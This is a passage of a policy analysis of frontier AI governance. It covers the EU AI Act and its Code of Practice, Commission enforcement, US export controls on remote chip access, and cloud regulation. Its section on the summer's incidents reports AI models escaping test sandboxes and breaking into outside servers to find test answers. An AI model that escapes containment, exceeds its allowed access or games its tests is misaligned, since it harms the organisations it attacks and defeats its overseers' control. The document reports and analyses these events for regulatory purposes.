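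The government also stopped Fable 5 while leaving GPT-5.5 on sale, and gave no public reason for treating them differently. Officials may have had good evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous. But Lin later found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic in March, so outsiders cannot assume that safety was the only motive in June.

Courts can correct such mistakes, but slowly. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, and the D.C. Circuit ruled more than three weeks after that period ended. Export orders are even harder to challenge in court.

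These powers have also proved better at stopping a company than at making it do something. The June directive clearly changed what Anthropic did, since the company plainly wanted to keep selling both models. The Pentagon's campaign did Anthropic serious harm but did not make it accept the Pentagon's terms. Safety rules mostly require companies to do things, such as testing every model before release or reporting every serious incident, and to keep doing them when no official is watching. An export order or a purchasing ban cannot easily require that.

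Congress could let the executive keep acting quickly but set some limits. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, for example, would apply only to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Act had been in force in June, Commerce would have had to show that a jailbreak for finding software flaws met that standard. If it had shown this, it could have suspended the model for Americans as well.

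## How far does the EU AI Act bind frontier developers?

The European Union already has a statute on the most capable AI models, while the US Congress is still debating one. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than thirty companies and fined none of them.

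### What developers have to do

The Act regulates the "provider" of a model, which for a frontier model is usually the company that developed it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works and share some of that information with the authorities and with businesses that build on it. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The copyright policy must respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes a partial exemption for open-source models that does not cover those with "systemic risk".

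The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Commission can add other models to this group, for example because they act with unusual autonomy. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems but left all of these duties in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

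The Act does not specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice is more detailed, but providers can show compliance in another way instead of signing it. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it. They set their own limit on acceptable risk and promise not to release a model that exceeds it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. New York's legislators sought a similar rule but lost it in negotiations over the RAISE Act.

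### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over these providers, in ascending order, are to:

1. request documents and information
2. evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts
3. require the provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk
4. require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
5. fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

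The Commission can impose a fine without going through every step. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, points out that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission must first tell the company its findings and let it respond, and the company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

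Specialists disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it can. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are "the height" of its powers. The disagreement is mostly explained by Article 93 of the Act, which lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, but it cannot itself disconnect a model running on servers in Virginia. The American export order that took Fable 5 offline in June was harder to ignore, because wilfully violating export controls is a crime.

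### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the following June the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of all "foundation models", as people then called them.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which large developers had lobbied heavily, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models out of the law, and the dispute put the whole Act at risk.

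The compromise reached in December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy had wanted to rely on codes of conduct, without penalties at first. The Act does allow fines for providers, but it leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice that providers help to write, so the argument over how strict the rules should be carried on into the drafting of the code.

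### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code and invited nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, to comment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Three of the commitments changed in different ways.

| | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
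|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data obtained from other companies** | Check for copyright problems before signing a contract for a dataset | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the supplier's web crawler obeyed opt-outs | No commitment |
| **Large-scale discrimination** | On the main list of systemic risks | On a list of further risks that developers may consider | Still off the main list, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
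| **Testing by outsiders** | Independent assessment where appropriate | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, except for models similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The commitment on other companies' data became weaker and then disappeared. The trade group CCIA had complained in March 2025 about "far-reaching obligations regarding copyright". The deletion fits what industry wanted, although participants' private comments might show that someone else was responsible. Copyright law still applies to a developer that buys a dataset of pirated books, but the developer no longer promises to ask where the books came from.

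Critics of the third draft recovered some of what they had lost on discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, objecting that the Code was narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, quit the process because the draft neglected risks to reliable information. The final text requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but to analyse only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

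CCIA also objected to "burdensome external risk assessments", mostly without success. Outside testing went from a vague aspiration in the first draft to a commitment in the final one. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could become a large loophole, since few organisations are qualified to test frontier models. However, a developer has to search early, for instance through a public call, before it can use the exception.

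### Was the Code worth the concessions?

Critics say industry weakened the Code. Organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers called the final copyright chapter a missed opportunity. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the text, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

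Most large developers signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted all of it, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Without the Code, the Commission would have to argue with each developer about what a phrase such as "assess and mitigate" requires. The Code is also stricter than the Act in places. Gardhouse and colleagues find that malicious misuse of AI agents gets relatively little attention in the Act, while the Code requires extensive precautions against it.

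Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions overreach, even after the experts had removed the commitment on other companies' data. That concession did not win over the two American developers most hostile to the Code, though it may have helped keep others. None of the 26 original signatories was Chinese. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has said it may send them more requests for information.

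The number of companies that signed the Code is weaker evidence of success than it looks, for two reasons. First, as with California's SB 53, several of them were partly promising to continue what they already did, although the reports to the AI Office and the deadlines for reporting incidents were newer. Second, if the Code had not been ready or good enough by August 2025, the Act allowed the Commission to issue its own common rules instead, and these would have bound Meta too. Those rules might have been later or worse, because the Commission would have been writing them with few technical staff and facing more hostile companies.

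### The summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, broke out and used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

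Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model a real internet connection when it was supposed to be in a simulation. According to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, the attacks were fairly simple and exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services. MLex reports that another incident came to light around the start of September, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

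The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its enforcement powers began, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents some of the providers that have to answer the requests. More than 30 companies around the world received one, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on sale. It also asked about security, including whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not escape.

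In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

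On 6 November the AI Office wrote to the two companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Accounts differ slightly on when the questions about incidents began. Bloomberg's anonymous sources say that the October requests already concerned the break-ins. But Virkkunen said in an interview, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, that the earlier requests were general and the specific questions about incidents went out in November.

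The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month, though the decision could slip to January. The proceedings had not begun, and a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

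Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to address Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and one had never been on sale. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

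On the narrow reading of the Act, that model is out of scope. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. The policy behind this is sensible. Developers test dangerous capabilities to find them before release, and legislators did not want a researcher to need a compliance file for every experiment.

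The wider reading starts from the conditions in Weil's advice. A developer might use an unreleased model to write the software for its next product, which could make the model essential to it. A break-in might expose Europeans' personal data, which would affect their rights. This may be partly why the Commission has asked which incidents affected Europe. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

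A second argument is that the duties begin before a model is released. According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and that the duties apply from then on. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The defence could answer that these duties apply only to a provider whose model eventually reaches the market. On that reading, a developer that keeps its best model in-house would never owe them for that model.

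Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. An attack on another company's servers may not count as such testing, even though it happens in the real world, because the Act defines the term as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither developer intended its model to leave. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but judges would have to base their ruling on the Act's text.

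The Commission's easiest case against OpenAI is probably about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had to assess and reduce that model's risks whether or not it was also testing the model. The Commission could treat the break-in as evidence that the assessment was inadequate, without claiming any power over the test. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents show risk assessment failed during internal research. This approach would leave the unreleased model unregulated, even though that model apparently did more of the damage.

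Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say now how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption turns out to be broad, he thinks legislators should amend the Act.

The Act's reporting rules have a similar gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to do so but may not require companies to report future incidents.

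### What the AI Office can find out for itself

The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. If all 72 worked only on the companies that received requests in August, there would be about two people per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that five MEPs from different parties warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

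The office can get help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and hire outside evaluators. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, suggests that it concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage, since most of the risk comes from a handful of developers, but it would leave the office little time for its other work, such as checking whether smaller providers respect copyright.

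The EU has also had difficulty getting access to models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model directly, The Decoder reports, although it has no power to compel access. Anthropic trusted the institute enough to give it access, and the institute had the staff to use it. The Commission could not demand access until August. Anthropic agreed only weeks before then, so the approaching deadline may have influenced its decision.

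The AI Office still learns most of what it knows from what developers choose or remember to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several non-profits and researchers say that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A company that understated its training computation, for instance, might avoid the systemic-risk duties altogether.

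Incident reports are also incomplete. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said one reason was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A fine for late reporting might make a careless company report sooner, but would not help if the company had not noticed the break-in. The November questions about monitoring are therefore at least as important as the count of past incidents.

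### Pressure from Washington

Nearly all the frontier developers the Commission supervises are American, and the US government has opposed its rules from early on. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the Code of Practice. The final text still came out, more than two months after its May deadline.

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. The Commission still sent its first AI Act requests the following month, but the threat may have more effect on stronger forms of enforcement. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington. If the proceedings are delayed until January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the cause was diplomacy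 or the volume of documents. European leaders hope that Trump's midterm losses have weakened his position.

Europe's dependence on American models also gives their developers structural power. Europe has Mistral but no developer at the frontier, so ordering OpenAI to withdraw a model would take it away from European hospitals, banks and software companies. A fine is the more likely penalty because it would not interrupt anyone's service. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to change a frontier developer's behaviour.

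## Can states control access to computing power through cloud providers?

The EU's AI Office and US states learn about frontier models mainly from the companies that train them. Cloud providers are another possible point of control because they can identify their customers and cut them off. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and few data centres can house that many.

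The United States has begun to use this leverage against China. Since 19 November 2026 a federal rule has required licences when data centres abroad rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from American chips. The rule is meant to slow down a rival country, not to make models safer, but a safety regulator working through cloud providers would meet many of the same problems.

### What a provider can see

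A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. It can often recognize a large training run from this information, because such a run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, while the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls.

Cloud providers usually cannot see what their customers are computing. Contracts and encryption keep providers out of customers' data and code, as banks and hospitals on the same clouds expect. A model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons could look identical to the provider. In some newer training methods, a model generates millions of answers and learns from the best ones, which makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

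Each provider also sees only the work a customer runs on its own servers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so each may be unable to tell from its own records whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations. If a customer resells the capacity, the provider may not know who is using it.

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to propose the training reports, and the department appears not to have finalised the rule since.

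The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, went much further. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. China and other countries under arms embargoes would have got no advanced chips, and dozens of countries in between, including India and Poland, would have had national quotas. Cloud companies could have built outside the quotas with Commerce's approval. One condition was that companies with worldwide approval keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations,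 according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Nvidia and Oracle criticized it, Microsoft asked the new administration to relax it, and some allied governments also objected. In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress considered a narrower solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could seriously threaten national security (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

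Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smuggling probably explains part of this, but data centres that served Chinese customers remotely had less need to smuggle chips.

### The rule of November 2026

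Commerce issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule is "interim final", which means that it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce cited the 2018 export-control act as its authority for not taking comments first. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

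The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of the chips concerned, a measure of their computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters in China, Macau or more than 20 other places under US arms embargoes, and their subsidiaries elsewhere.

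According to National Law Review, 758 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would exceed the limit, as would 334 of the newer B200s. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, and each B200 has about 36,000.

A chip seller must obtain information about its data centre customer's checks on its own users, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. This gives the seller a reason to ask even when asking could lose it the sale.

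The rule also covers intermediaries. A licence may be needed if a customer with no Chinese owners uses the data centre to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres therefore also have to ask their customers who their own customers are.

The duties continue after delivery. Suppose Selat, an invented data-centre company in Malaysia, owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them, about 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese developer. This is just under the limit. If the developer asks for another 100, which would bring the total to about 12.7 million, Selat needs a licence before it agrees, even though no chip has moved.

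Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Commerce will consider each application separately. On paper, this is more generous than its policy on direct chip sales to restricted companies, where it presumes it will refuse a licence except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau.

The rule makes an exception for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided the system does not generate new text, images or other content and the supplier reports the arrangement to Commerce. This exception is uncertain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, according to the rule's introduction, data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

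The US Commerce Department also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it considers smuggling a particular risk there. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This favours American cloud companies over local ones, although the American companies still need a licence to rent computing power above the limit to Chinese customers. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

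### How much could a company train under the limit?

The calculation below compares the limit with the thresholds in laws on frontier AI. It assumes that the chips use 16-bit numbers, run without interruption and achieve 40% of their maximum speed, a typical rate for a well-run training job.

- One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so 758 can perform about 7.5 × 10^17.
- At 40% utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
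- 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years.
- 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take just over a year.

Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Newer chips would not shorten them much, because the limit allows fewer of them.

A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit therefore could not train a frontier model in any useful time. It could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, adapt an existing model, or run one for paying customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 758 H100s, the same training would take about five months.

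The rule is stricter than it looks if all of a data centre's Chinese customers share one allowance, because ten start-ups with 80 chips each would together exceed it. Most law firms describe the limit as applying to restricted "companies" together, but Katten refers to a single company and advises data centres to track each customer group.

### Splitting the work between data centres

A developer might try to stay under the limit at each site by spreading its chips across many data centres. Twenty sites with 750 H100s each would give it 15,000 chips. If these worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over six months.

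Commerce anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" as one data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked, which makes it difficult for one cloud company to split a large Chinese customer's computing among its own sites.

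It would be easier for the developer to rent from twenty unrelated companies and connect the sites with its own software. It could perhaps use training methods in which distant groups of chips work mostly alone and occasionally exchange results, though it is unclear how well these methods work for frontier models. The sites might then count as linked, but each operator would see only a customer with 750 chips and some outside traffic, and would need a licence only if it knew about the other sites.

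Many other uses would not require the sites to be connected. A developer can run separate experiments at each site or serve different users from each. Splitting work across sites therefore weakens controls on using models more than controls on training them. A government could close the gap by combining every provider's customer records, but the new rule creates no such register. The monthly reports cover chip shipments and would not show who rents the chips afterwards.

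The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review. It would not require a Chinese company to get a licence to rent 10,000 chips in Texas. American officials have more legal power over a data centre in Texas than over one in Malaysia, but they may not know which customers to look for. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to check who their customers were.

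### Does Commerce have the power to do this?

The Commerce Department had previously advised cloud companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as expanding the department's authority. WilmerHale infers that the department thought it needed a new statute, but the department now claims much of the same power without one.

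The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is strong for new shipments, because sending a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export and the government has long restricted exports based on what the recipient would do with them. Refusing to send chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese developers is much like refusing to send machine tools to a factory that will make missiles.

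A chip that is already abroad is a harder case. Commerce says that a data centre makes an "in-country transfer" when it starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose. The 2018 act helps Commerce because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, although nobody would normally say that Selat had transferred a chip by renting out time on it. Selat could reply that it is still the user of the chips and still uses them to run a data centre. The department's old advice would support Selat, because if the customer receives no item, it is hard to see how the customer has become its user.

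The department's support for the bill is weaker evidence that it lacks the power now. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have, to avoid years of litigation. Still, since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and a reading that contradicts the agency's earlier advice is less likely to persuade them.

Commerce has also reinterpreted a 2023 rule that required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in China. It says the rule already covered data centres where a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. If Selat had owned only 1,000 chips, the 700 it rented to the Chinese developer would have exceeded this threshold while staying under the new limit. Commerce says companies in violation should report themselves.

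Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The 2023 rule did not explicitly cover rented computing power, and a company that had read the department's advice could reasonably have concluded that the rule didn't apply to it. Courts are usually reluctant to let an agency punish someone who had no fair warning. Companies may report themselves anyway, because an operator that needs licences for its next chips has good reason to avoid a dispute with the office that grants them.

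Withholding future chips is also the main way to put pressure on a foreign company that American courts cannot easily reach. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by continuing to operate after 90 days without a licence. Instead, the rule contains a warning of "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its chips every few years, as long as American chips are better than the alternatives. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

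### Lobbying over chips

Chipmakers lose sales because of export controls, but large cloud companies sometimes benefit. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced AI chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. Microsoft, a very large buyer of Nvidia's chips, publicly supported the bill, and press reports said that Amazon, another very large buyer, supported it privately. Microsoft had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited where it could build data centres, so its position on export controls seems to depend on which companies they hurt.

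Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to keep the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill. Banks has said the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Nvidia also won the administration's permission in December 2025 to sell the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the Commerce Department's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since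 stopped selling H200s to China.

These approvals included 150,000 chips for the Chinese company Tencent, almost 200 times the number of H100s needed to exceed the new rental limit. The two policies are consistent, because the sales also needed licences, but they show how much depends on the officials who decide each application. The new rule could block most large rentals to Chinese companies, or it could lead to a lot of paperwork and few refusals.

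Congress now wants to leave officials less discretion. In July 2026 Senator Banks got a new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. The House's version had nothing comparable. After weeks of critical press coverage of Nvidia's business with China, leaders of both parties in Congress backed adding chip controls to the final text. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include three measures, according to Eastland's anonymous sources.

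The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The Act would also restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines, although equipment makers won a concession that lets them apply for permission to service restricted machines in China.

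Nvidia's change in fortunes is roughly what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. The company got what it wanted in 2025, when few people outside Washington followed chip exports, and was losing a year later, when the subject was in the news. It could still lobby for changes because neither chamber had voted on the final bill, but measures in the must-pass defence bill are more likely to become law than most legislation.

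If Congress enacts the remote-access provisions, they could give Commerce clear authority over future rentals, depending on their wording. They would do less to support the department's claim that some past rentals were illegal, because Congress would be granting a power that the department says it has had since 2023.

Days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report a chip's location for government audits. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. No law yet required the software, so the threat of one is the most likely explanation for Nvidia's decision. The software could help catch smugglers, but location reports would not reveal that a Chinese company was secretly renting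 a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would correctly report that it was in Malaysia.

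## Can states regulate the largest cloud companies themselves?

The export rule of November 2026 uses cloud providers to control their customers. Governments also have reasons to regulate the providers themselves, because banks, hospitals and ministries run on their servers. Europe has gone furthest, with rules on resilience (whether services survive a failure), competition (whether customers can leave) and sovereignty (whether a foreign government can access the data). These rules show how well a state can direct companies it depends on, although legislators did not design them to make AI safer.

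### A market that few customers leave

AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, such as rented processing and storage, across the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google had 5–10%. These figures come from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Worldwide, AWS had 28% of the cloud market in early 2026, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

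Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out, and customers often have to rewrite software they built for one company's cloud. Their staff may also know only one system. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year, but this was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

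Governments also find it hard to switch cloud providers. AWS and Microsoft appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to the British public sector. Moving a tax system can take years, and the provider knows this, which weakens a ministry's threat to take its business elsewhere. Ordering a provider to stop operating would shut down some of the state's own services. Governments have more leverage over new contracts, although smaller providers complained to the CMA that some contracts were not fairly put out to tender. They also said the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The smaller providers compete for the same contracts, so they have an interest in making these complaints.

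### Supervising the banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial regulators supervise technology companies that banks and insurers rely on. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the regulators designated 19 companies as critical in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The others include Bloomberg, IBM and the data-centre company Equinix, according to PwC Legal. The regulators worked from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They therefore did not have to rely on the providers' own accounts of who used them.

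The regulators can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a provider obstructs them, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But their recommendations are not binding. If a provider rejects one, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service. This would also hurt the banks, which would have to move their systems.

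DORA's clearest effect so far is on contracts. It requires financial firms to include certain terms in their cloud contracts, such as rights to audit the provider and help with moving to another provider. AWS, Google and Microsoft all wrote standard addenda for these customers. The requirement strengthens a bank's negotiating position because the bank cannot legally sign without those terms.

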